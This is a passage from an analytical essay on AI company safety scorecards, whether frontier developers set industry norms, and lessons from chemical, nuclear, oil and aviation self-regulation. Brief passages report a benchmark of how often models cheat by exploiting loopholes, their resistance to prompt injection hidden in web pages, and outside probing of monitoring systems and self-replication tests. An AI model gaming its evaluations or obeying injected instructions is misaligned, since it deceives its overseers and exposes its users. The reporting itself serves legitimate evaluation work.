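| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
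| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Eight companies appear in both of the last two editions. Meta's letter grade rose, four companies' grades fell (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and three stayed the same. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but that took its score across the grade boundary at 2.3. Seven of the eight scores fell. The three leaders lost less than 0.1 points each, while xAI and DeepSeek lost more than half a point. The average for the eight dropped from 1.56 to 1.39.

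This was the opposite of upward convergence, but over only seven months. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the pauses that followed and the promises of embedded evaluators.

### The gap among the same seven companies

The next table includes only the seven companies that appear in all three of the most recent editions. The institute keeps adding companies, and this can distort the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Among all scored companies, that gap grew from 2.27 in July 2025 to 2.33 a year later, but only because Mistral joined the index in last place.

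| Same seven companies | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| Gap between Anthropic and the lowest | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| Average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the average score rose by 0.07 and the gap shrank by 0.08. This technically meets the definition of upward convergence, but both changes are tiny compared with the swings during the year. By December 2025, the average had risen by almost a quarter of a point and the gap had shrunk by more than a quarter. Most of that improvement was gone by July 2026.

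The evidence of convergence is better among the three leading companies. Over the year, Google DeepMind gained 0.25 points, OpenAI 0.18 and Anthropic 0.02, so Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind fell from 0.88 to 0.65.

The other four companies' average barely changed because xAI's loss of 0.58 points nearly cancelled out gains of 0.26 each by Meta and Z.ai and 0.10 by DeepSeek. Five of Anthropic's six rivals improved, all by more than Anthropic did, which is some evidence for a race to the top. But xAI's decline matters a great deal for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose to use its model, Grok.

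The 2024 letter grades allow a rough comparison over a longer period, assuming the institute rounded scores the same way then. Meta's F means it scored below 0.7, so it had gained at least 0.62 points by July 2026. Anthropic's C means it scored at least 2.0, so it gained at most 0.66. OpenAI gained between 0.58 and 0.98. Meta and OpenAI therefore probably caught up a little with Anthropic over the 19 months. xAI and Z.ai both scored lower in July 2026 than in 2024.

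The Future of Life Institute's descriptions are more pessimistic than its scores. In July 2025 it wrote that the gap between companies was widening because nothing obliged the less motivated ones to keep up. That December, the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) described a "clear and growing divide", although the gap among the same seven companies had just narrowed. It placed the divide in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, but judging by the letter grades, the gap between the top three companies and the other four had grown only in safety frameworks.

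### How a company can weaken its promises and gain marks

The domain grades help explain what the overall scores measure, and the clearest example is the grade for Anthropic's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the company a C+ in that domain. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the next edition raised the grade to a B-.

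The reviewers had objected to such "moving goalposts", and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. But it also praised the framework for being comparatively detailed and for promising outside audits. The reviewers seem to have decided that the additions outweighed what Anthropic had removed. That may be a reasonable judgement of the whole document, but it makes a rising grade for safety frameworks weak evidence that companies have become more willing to stop.

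The top three companies' grades for risk assessment converged because the leaders got worse. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, while Google DeepMind stayed at a C+. Despite the shared grade, OpenAI was now narrowly ahead because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. Meta rose from a D to a D+, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek fell from the D range to an F.

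Existential safety is the domain closest to Anthropic's reason for existing, and every company does badly in it. Anthropic received a D in both 2025 editions and a D+ in 2026. OpenAI improved more, from an F to a D and then a D+, and Google DeepMind went from a D- to a D. Every other company received an F each time. The Future of Life Institute puts the 2026 ceiling at C- in its text, which is consistent with its more precise table, where the highest grade is a D+.

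The leaders have therefore moved closer together in this domain without raising the other companies' standards, and the reviewers consider the level they have reached "entirely inadequate". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has served on every panel since at least July 2025, wants companies to show that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, which he says is the requirement for nuclear reactors. By his account, company leaders admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. The differences between companies are small compared with the gap between those estimates and his target.

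### How far to trust the changes

DeepSeek's scores suggest that the index is very noisy. The company's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months, then fell to 0.47 seven months later. Its grade for information sharing went from an F to a C- to a D-.

Some of DeepSeek's temporary improvement may have been real. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with helping to set standards and noted that its employees had become more outspoken about risk. But the institute had also changed its method. In July it had admitted that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores. For the next edition, Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, joined the panel.

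The panel had six members in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026, and only four people served all three times. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 to 37. Those added in December 2025 included whether a company had signed the EU's code of practice, so Meta's refusal to sign could lower its score further.

The latest results might be explained by a panel that was stricter about missing information, which would penalise the companies that publish least, mostly those at the bottom. If the panel had been stricter with everyone, the top three scores would have fallen too, but they hardly changed.

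Companies' grades also depend partly on whether they answer the institute's questionnaire, which gives reviewers more evidence and was itself an indicator in the 2025 editions. OpenAI, Zhipu and xAI answered it in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that December. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond for the 2026 edition, so Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped. Meta's score rose in that edition and xAI's fell. Some of these changes may reflect willingness to answer the questionnaire, though it is only one indicator among dozens and cannot account for xAI's whole decline.

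The institute relies mostly on public documents and cannot check whether companies' claims are true. It left out some important precautions, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A developer that takes precautions without disclosing them can therefore get the same grade as one that takes none.

The graders' neutrality is also open to question. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose strategy chief argued with Amodei over Anthropic's federal bill. A panel worried about extinction will grade every company harshly on existential safety. That lowers the scores but does not obviously distort the trend.

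Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though customers can add whatever safeguards they need. This could explain some of Mistral's low score. But Alibaba and Z.ai also release the weights of many models, and both scored more than twice as high.

### Other scorecards

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, access, and what happens after release. Because the index measures disclosure in general rather than safety, a company with a dangerous model could still score well. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

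Companies' openness probably changed less than their average scores, which rose for a year and then fell. For the 2025 edition, the researchers added new indicators on training data, usage and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding low-scoring companies can lower the average even if no company discloses less. If ten companies average 58 and three more join with 20 each, the average falls to about 49. Still, the researchers found that companies had become less open about their training data, computing power and the use and effects of their models.

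The 2025 scores showed little sign of convergence, ranging from 14 for xAI and the image generator Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Anthropic was in the middle of the ranking with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. These companies were not following IBM's example on transparency, and Anthropic was not setting one. Companies that had signed the EU's code tended to score slightly higher, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

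SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve published safety frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion.

That figure is a useful estimate of how far imitation alone could take the industry. A company at the bottom could gain 44 percentage points by copying its peers. Even the company with the best framework could gain 17 points, because good ideas are spread across several companies and the leader has not adopted them all. But if every company copied perfectly, they would all still lack about half of what SaferAI thinks a framework needs. Some company would have to invent the rest, or a regulator would have to require it.

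In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute based its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's ratings, so the two will tend to agree, and SaferAI's work does not independently confirm the institute's results.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, graded 16 companies on eight commitments, which the first companies signed up to in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

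All 16 companies had agreed to the same list of commitments, so the spread in their scores shows that a shared promise does little to make companies behave alike. The result for weight security needs more caution because the scores are based only on what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether the companies were converging.

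A new scorecard tests the models themselves instead of relying on documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, which runs 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

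Models rank differently depending on the danger being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, an open one from Nvidia. Google had the best result on this test and one of the worst on another, with different models. A single grade per company doesn't show this difference. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top. Repeated results would measure convergence much better than any grade based on policies, but there is only one set so far.

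### What scores cannot explain

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show who influenced whom, because Meta's score would rise by the same amount whether the company was responding to Anthropic's example, a European deadline or a public scandal.

The details behind a grade are sometimes more informative than the grade itself. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement terms. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match OpenAI. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared more about their policies with the institute, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon.

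This is upward convergence, and peer comparison seems to have helped cause it. But OpenAI set the example in response to a scandal, an outside group turned it into a standard, and Anthropic was one of the companies catching up.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in believing this. His evidence is that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, when hardly any were interested at first. That suggests they care how they compare with their rivals, though answering a questionnaire is one of the easiest ways to show it.

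## Whether setting norms requires building at the frontier

In a reply to Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei said the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly." But groups that build no models, such as the Future of Life Institute, also try to change how companies behave. If these groups can set norms nearly as well, the race to the top is a weaker reason for Anthropic to build frontier models.

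Being at the frontier might help a company set norms. It could give the company access to the strongest models, let it prove that a safety practice is affordable, and make lawmakers and rivals more likely to listen to it.

### METR's part in the first frameworks

The idea behind the first safety frameworks came largely from ARC Evals, the nonprofit that became METR. It studied whether AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems, and had tested GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* lists prototypes of these tests among the slow and expensive checks that OpenAI ran on GPT-4. In July 2023, several companies promised the White House they would test their models for self-replication.

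ARC Evals and Paul Christiano were working on the idea that a developer should state in advance which abilities its safeguards could not handle. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its first Responsible Scaling Policy "in the spirit of" their framework and developed its self-replication test in consultation with them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework.

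ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's policy came out. The paper recommends that a developer set limits on dangerous abilities, say which protections it relies on, test for early warning signs, prepare to pause, and let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments. It came with sample wording for companies and simpler guidance for developers behind the frontier.

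ARC Evals (now METR) hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would compare and criticise these policies, and that regulators could eventually build on them. Much of this happened. OpenAI published its policy that December, METR later compared the companies' policies itself, and California made publishing one a legal requirement.

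METR supplied the general idea, helped with some of the tests and later tracked who had done what. Anthropic worked out the safety levels and was the first to commit. It may not have needed much persuading, because it had announced in March 2023 that it planned to make public commitments of this kind.

METR also had closer ties to AI companies than its nonprofit status suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, spent months trying to get companies to adopt it. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees. METR's success shows that people who don't build frontier models can originate a norm, but a group without such connections might have found it harder to get companies to listen.

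### Who proposed each norm and who adopted it first

The table compares the origins of five norms. "Led" means that the company had the top model on Epoch's index at the time.

| Norm | Who proposed it | First known adopter | Did the adopter lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests, such as those for self-replication | ARC Evals, now METR | OpenAI and Anthropic, by March 2023 | OpenAI did, Anthropic did not |
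| Third-party testing | ARC Evals, later joined by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI and Anthropic, by March 2023 | OpenAI did, Anthropic did not |
| Safety frameworks | ARC Evals and Christiano | Anthropic, September 2023 | No, GPT-4 led |
| Incident reporting | Mainly legislators and regulators | No clear voluntary adopter | Does not apply |
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Anthropic, after shorter exercises with METR | Anthropic, September 2026 | No, but it was close to the top |

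The first two rows describe the same early tests, so they are not independent evidence. Companies had already tested their own models for other dangers, so ARC Evals did not invent such testing. Still, nonprofits and governments proposed most of these norms, and the first company to adopt a norm was not always the leader.

Incident reporting rules draw the least on any company's example. California's SB 1047 included a 72-hour reporting deadline in 2024, which Anthropic tried to extend. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code of practice sets deadlines by severity, with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. These rules build on older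 ways of handling emergencies, and writing them didn't require developing a frontier model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, have influence because developers care what they find. Even xAI once cited the institute in a report. But neither can test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access or a law requires it.

### What outsiders can supply

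In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called working with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways to reduce AI's risks. Outsiders can do some of this work without building such models. Researchers outside the frontier companies published work on sparse autoencoders in the same year as Anthropic, and METR's staff have looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems.

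Anthropic has information that a university lacks, because it can see how millions of people use its models. Amodei told Calvin that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A trailing developer would also see attempted misuse, but probably less of it from people who want the most capable model.

Having the best model matters less for slower research. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such long studies end. A researcher who started with a model a few months behind would have had much the same problem.

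Access to frontier models for safety research is also a reason for somebody to build them, but not necessarily Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google would build them anyway. Anthropic's presence adds access only if those two would do less safety research or admit fewer outsiders without it. Both are plausible, since Anthropic gives METR better terms than OpenAI does.

It is much harder for an outsider to prove that a practice is affordable. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024, said that part of the company's main goal was to show that such policies were viable "as possible standards". A nonprofit can't show this, because it has no sales to lose. By 2026, Anthropic had reported that its level 3 safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies had adopted similar filters to block help with biological weapons.

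A trailing developer could provide part of this proof. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in every 100 harmless biology questions. A small company with no biologists among its customers could show that the filter works, but would learn almost nothing about how much business it loses. A leading company with many biologists among its customers would find out, and its rivals would have more reason to believe the result.

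The same credibility makes a retreat more damaging, which is why GovAI worried about the 2026 rewrite. If a nonprofit had changed its mind about pauses, other companies would have had less of an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Lawmakers listened to outsiders from the beginning. By the time ARC Evals published its account in September 2023, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, had publicly discussed responsible scaling. Donelan's department issued a list of best practices the next month. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, then used that list to assess Anthropic's policy, so the government was already setting a standard for the company. Academics and advocacy groups later did much of the work on the laws in California and the European code.

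Companies can still make a law easier to pass by showing that they already do what it requires. Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argued that voluntary policies would help regulation by showing what companies already do and making serious precautions seem legitimate. METR expected regulators to benefit from hiring people who had implemented the policies. A company slightly behind the frontier could provide both the example and the experienced staff, though a legislator worried about crippling the industry would probably be more reassured by the example of a leading company.

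### Whether rivals ignore companies that are behind

Some evidence supports Amodei's view that rivals pay more attention to a company at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not follow IBM's example on transparency. The coding start-up Magic published a fairly complete safety framework in 2024, but there is no sign that a larger company borrowed from it. By contrast, when Amodei promised to give evaluators employee-like access, Altman made the same promise within a day.

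These comparisons have other explanations. Companies may refuse to match IBM because disclosing their training data could expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. Magic published after three larger companies had set the pattern. Altman was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack.

Being at the frontier has not always been enough to set a norm, either. As far as Amodei knows, Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through third countries, and is still the only one. Its rivals surely noticed, since they could win the business it turned away. This suggests that whether a practice spreads depends at least as much on its cost as on the prominence of the company that starts it.

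### What the dates show

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index. OpenAI published its own framework that December. No Anthropic model led the index until Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, so if Anthropic did influence OpenAI's framework, it did so without having led. Google DeepMind published its framework that May, after Claude 3 Opus had taken the lead.

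Anthropic made its most demanding promise, the pause commitment, before it had ever led the field. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, when it was one of the leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 had just narrowly missed the lead, and the company had its first Mythos-class models.

This sequence is good evidence that a company can set a norm without leading, but not that a university, a small start-up or a company far behind could do the same. Anthropic was following closely. Its 2023 policy classed Claude 2 with "similar frontier models", and the company was already one of the few that OpenAI had reason to watch.

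They also don't show that commercial success made Anthropic less careful. In 2023, the company expected its level 3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. A promise to pause is easy to keep while no model is dangerous enough to trigger it, and it gets harder to keep as models improve. A trailing developer would have faced the same choice when its own models reached the thresholds, perhaps some months later.

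A company at the frontier has more to lose by pausing, but it can also wait longer before it falls behind. Anthropic used some of that time when it held back Mythos, and a developer six months behind could not have set that example. Anthropic's current promises to delay depend partly on having a significant lead, so getting further ahead could make it more willing to stop. But leads have usually lasted only weeks.

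### The need for a willing developer

Defenders of Anthropic can accept that outsiders had most of the ideas and still argue that a company had to adopt them. Christiano's views in 2023 support this argument. He thought a very good policy could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, but he worried mainly about whether developers would adopt such policies and carry them out well. ARC Evals was consulting several parties about its proposal, but Anthropic was the first major company to publish a policy.

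Rivals may also find it easier to dismiss a nonprofit than a competitor. If METR says that a developer should delay a model, the developer can reply that METR has never had to run a business, but it can't say that about Anthropic, which sells to many of the same customers. Christiano wanted outsiders to press other developers to adopt policies at least as good as Anthropic's. That request is easier to make once one company has adopted such a policy.

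The same argument applies to outside evaluation. Anthropic said in 2026 that broader review of its risk reports was not yet feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show them that there was demand. A nonprofit can train evaluators, but they will get regular work on unreleased models only if developers offer it or governments require it.

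This is a good argument for having at least one willing developer, but it does not fully justify starting a new one. OpenAI let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before any company had a safety framework. With ARC Evals offering a template and the British government asking for policies, OpenAI might have published the first framework within a few months, or it might have waited years. We cannot know which, because Anthropic published first.

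### The cost of another competitor

The benefits of Anthropic's frontier position must be weighed against the competitive pressure it puts on other developers. The release dates suggest that this pressure has had a modest effect, but they cannot show whether OpenAI and Google hurried because of Claude.

Some critics argue that Anthropic would influence other companies more if it stopped building frontier models. They say a company that gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction would get enormous attention, and might make its rivals' employees reconsider their own work. Defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the frontier would have one fewer developer willing to try new precautions. No frontier company has quit in this way, so neither side has much evidence.

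Staying slightly behind the frontier is a less drastic alternative. Anthropic could still have published the first safety framework, given evaluators access, supported state laws and shared most of its interpretability research. It would have lost the chance to withhold a model as strong as Mythos, and perhaps some influence over Altman in September 2026. It would also have had less money for research and fewer of the best recruits. But rivals would have had less reason to hurry if Anthropic's releases had only matched what customers could already buy.

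Once twelve companies had safety frameworks and several governments required them, the frameworks no longer depended on Anthropic being at the frontier. But each new Claude model adds competitive pressure for as long as Anthropic stays there. The race to the top can justify that pressure only if Anthropic keeps establishing practices that outsiders could not, and its rivals keep adopting them. The best candidate for such a practice so far is employee-like access for evaluators, which OpenAI has promised but not yet granted in full.

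## Voluntary leadership in other industries

AI companies have had safety frameworks for only about three years, and nobody can yet tell how many disasters they have prevented. Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades. The US government has collected pollution figures from individual chemical plants since 1987, so researchers can check whether companies that promised to do better went on to pollute less.

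### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

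Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the codes. Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits how far competitors can punish each other.

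King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below the typical level for a plant of its size and type.

Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The gap in yearly improvement was about a ninth of a standard deviation, which was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, but few companies had joined or left during the period, so that test had little power to detect a difference.

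After the programme started, non-members' yearly reductions in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it raised standards mostly among companies that had not joined. But the programme may have had little to do with the change. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry was improving mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

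Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical coming under political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nothing in Louisiana has changed. If membership reduces pollution, plants like the one in Louisiana should end up cleaner than similar plants whose owners did not join.

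Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The difference equals about four years of pollution cuts at the industry's average pace. An earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample, found no clear average effect in either direction, so it is uncertain how much harm the programme did, if any. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

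The same two economists found a much larger benefit for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. A likely reason why accidents fell and pollution did not is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. A company therefore has good reason to use other members' advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody makes it.

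### How membership can protect polluters

Two kinds of company had reasons to join Responsible Care. A company as large as DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain by improving standards even if others did nothing. A heavy polluter could join to share in the reputation that companies like DuPont were building. Economists call this adverse selection. After joining, it could also reduce its efforts because it faced less criticism, which is moral hazard.

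King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, companies would respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. When they all adopt the same code, good companies are harder to tell from bad ones. A polluter defending itself in court can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice.

Fishermen who agree to limit their catch have a more direct reason to keep their word than chemical companies did, because they will all suffer if the fish run out. The chemical companies wanted to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do through public relations without reducing pollution. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failed self-regulation often falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave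 the effort to others.

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certification from a third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has the required management system without finding out whether it works.

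The programme spread anyway. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, and other sectors had based programmes on it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The American nuclear industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of President Carter's panel on the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

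INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that these inspections covered 104 reactors, owned by 26 utilities, every 24 months. The utilities' chief executives hear the results in person. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

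Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, judged this self-regulation a success. King and Lenox cite his reasons why INPO had an easier task than Responsible Care. INPO dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

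The utilities also had a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor owners help pay for a major accident at any one plant. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney argues that the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's ratings also affect each plant's premiums with the industry's collective insurer, so a badly run plant can pay more even if it never has an accident.

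The evidence that INPO worked is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. The regulator was also responding to Three Mile Island and may deserve some of the credit.

The regulator did not always act, either. In 2001 its inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked the reactor the following February, they found corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into its steel vessel.

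### When the oil industry wrote its own standards

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, examines the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the association's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so those regulations were lax too.

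An oil industry version of INPO would have faced more obstacles than the original. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that that industry has far more companies and a much wider range of technology, which makes executives more worried about revealing trade secrets.

### The California effect

Standards can also rise because one government passes a strict law. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Companies that want to sell in a large market with strict rules have to comply, and may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make two versions. Once they have paid to comply, they also have a reason to support similar laws elsewhere, because those laws impose the same costs on their rivals.

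Vogel named the effect after California's car emissions limits, which were stricter than the federal ones and which other states later adopted. The effect also reached Europe. German carmakers that exported to the United States already built cars to strict American limits, and in the 1980s they were more willing to accept tighter European rules than French and Italian companies that mostly made small cars for Europe.

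A company has reason to sell its cleaner product everywhere when that costs less than making two versions. Suppose a carmaker sells 600,000 cars a year outside the market with strict rules, and keeping a second type of engine in production costs it $80 million a year. If the cleaner engine costs $100 more per car, using it in all those cars costs $60 million a year, so the company drops the dirtier engine. At $200 more per car, the total rises to $120 million, and the company keeps both engines.

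Offshore drilling shows how the effect can fail. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Many of these companies already used a comprehensive safety management system in the North Sea, but their trade association resisted a similar requirement in the United States until after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Unlike a carmaker, which can save money by making one kind of engine, an oil company can easily follow different procedures on different rigs.

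### What separated success from failure

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by Andrew King (Tuck School of Business), lists what effective programmes tend to have: pressure from government or campaigners; clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties; and a way to revise the rules. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that third-party checks achieve little on their own. The cases differ most clearly in what a laggard stood to lose. A nuclear plant could lose its insurance or its permission to operate, and a carmaker could lose access to the California market, while a chemical company that made slow progress was offered help.

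Customers can also punish a company with poor safety if they can see its failures. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make flying safer. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The oil spill commission also praised aviation regulators for relying on manufacturers' own engineers to help approve aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, later cast serious doubt on that arrangement.

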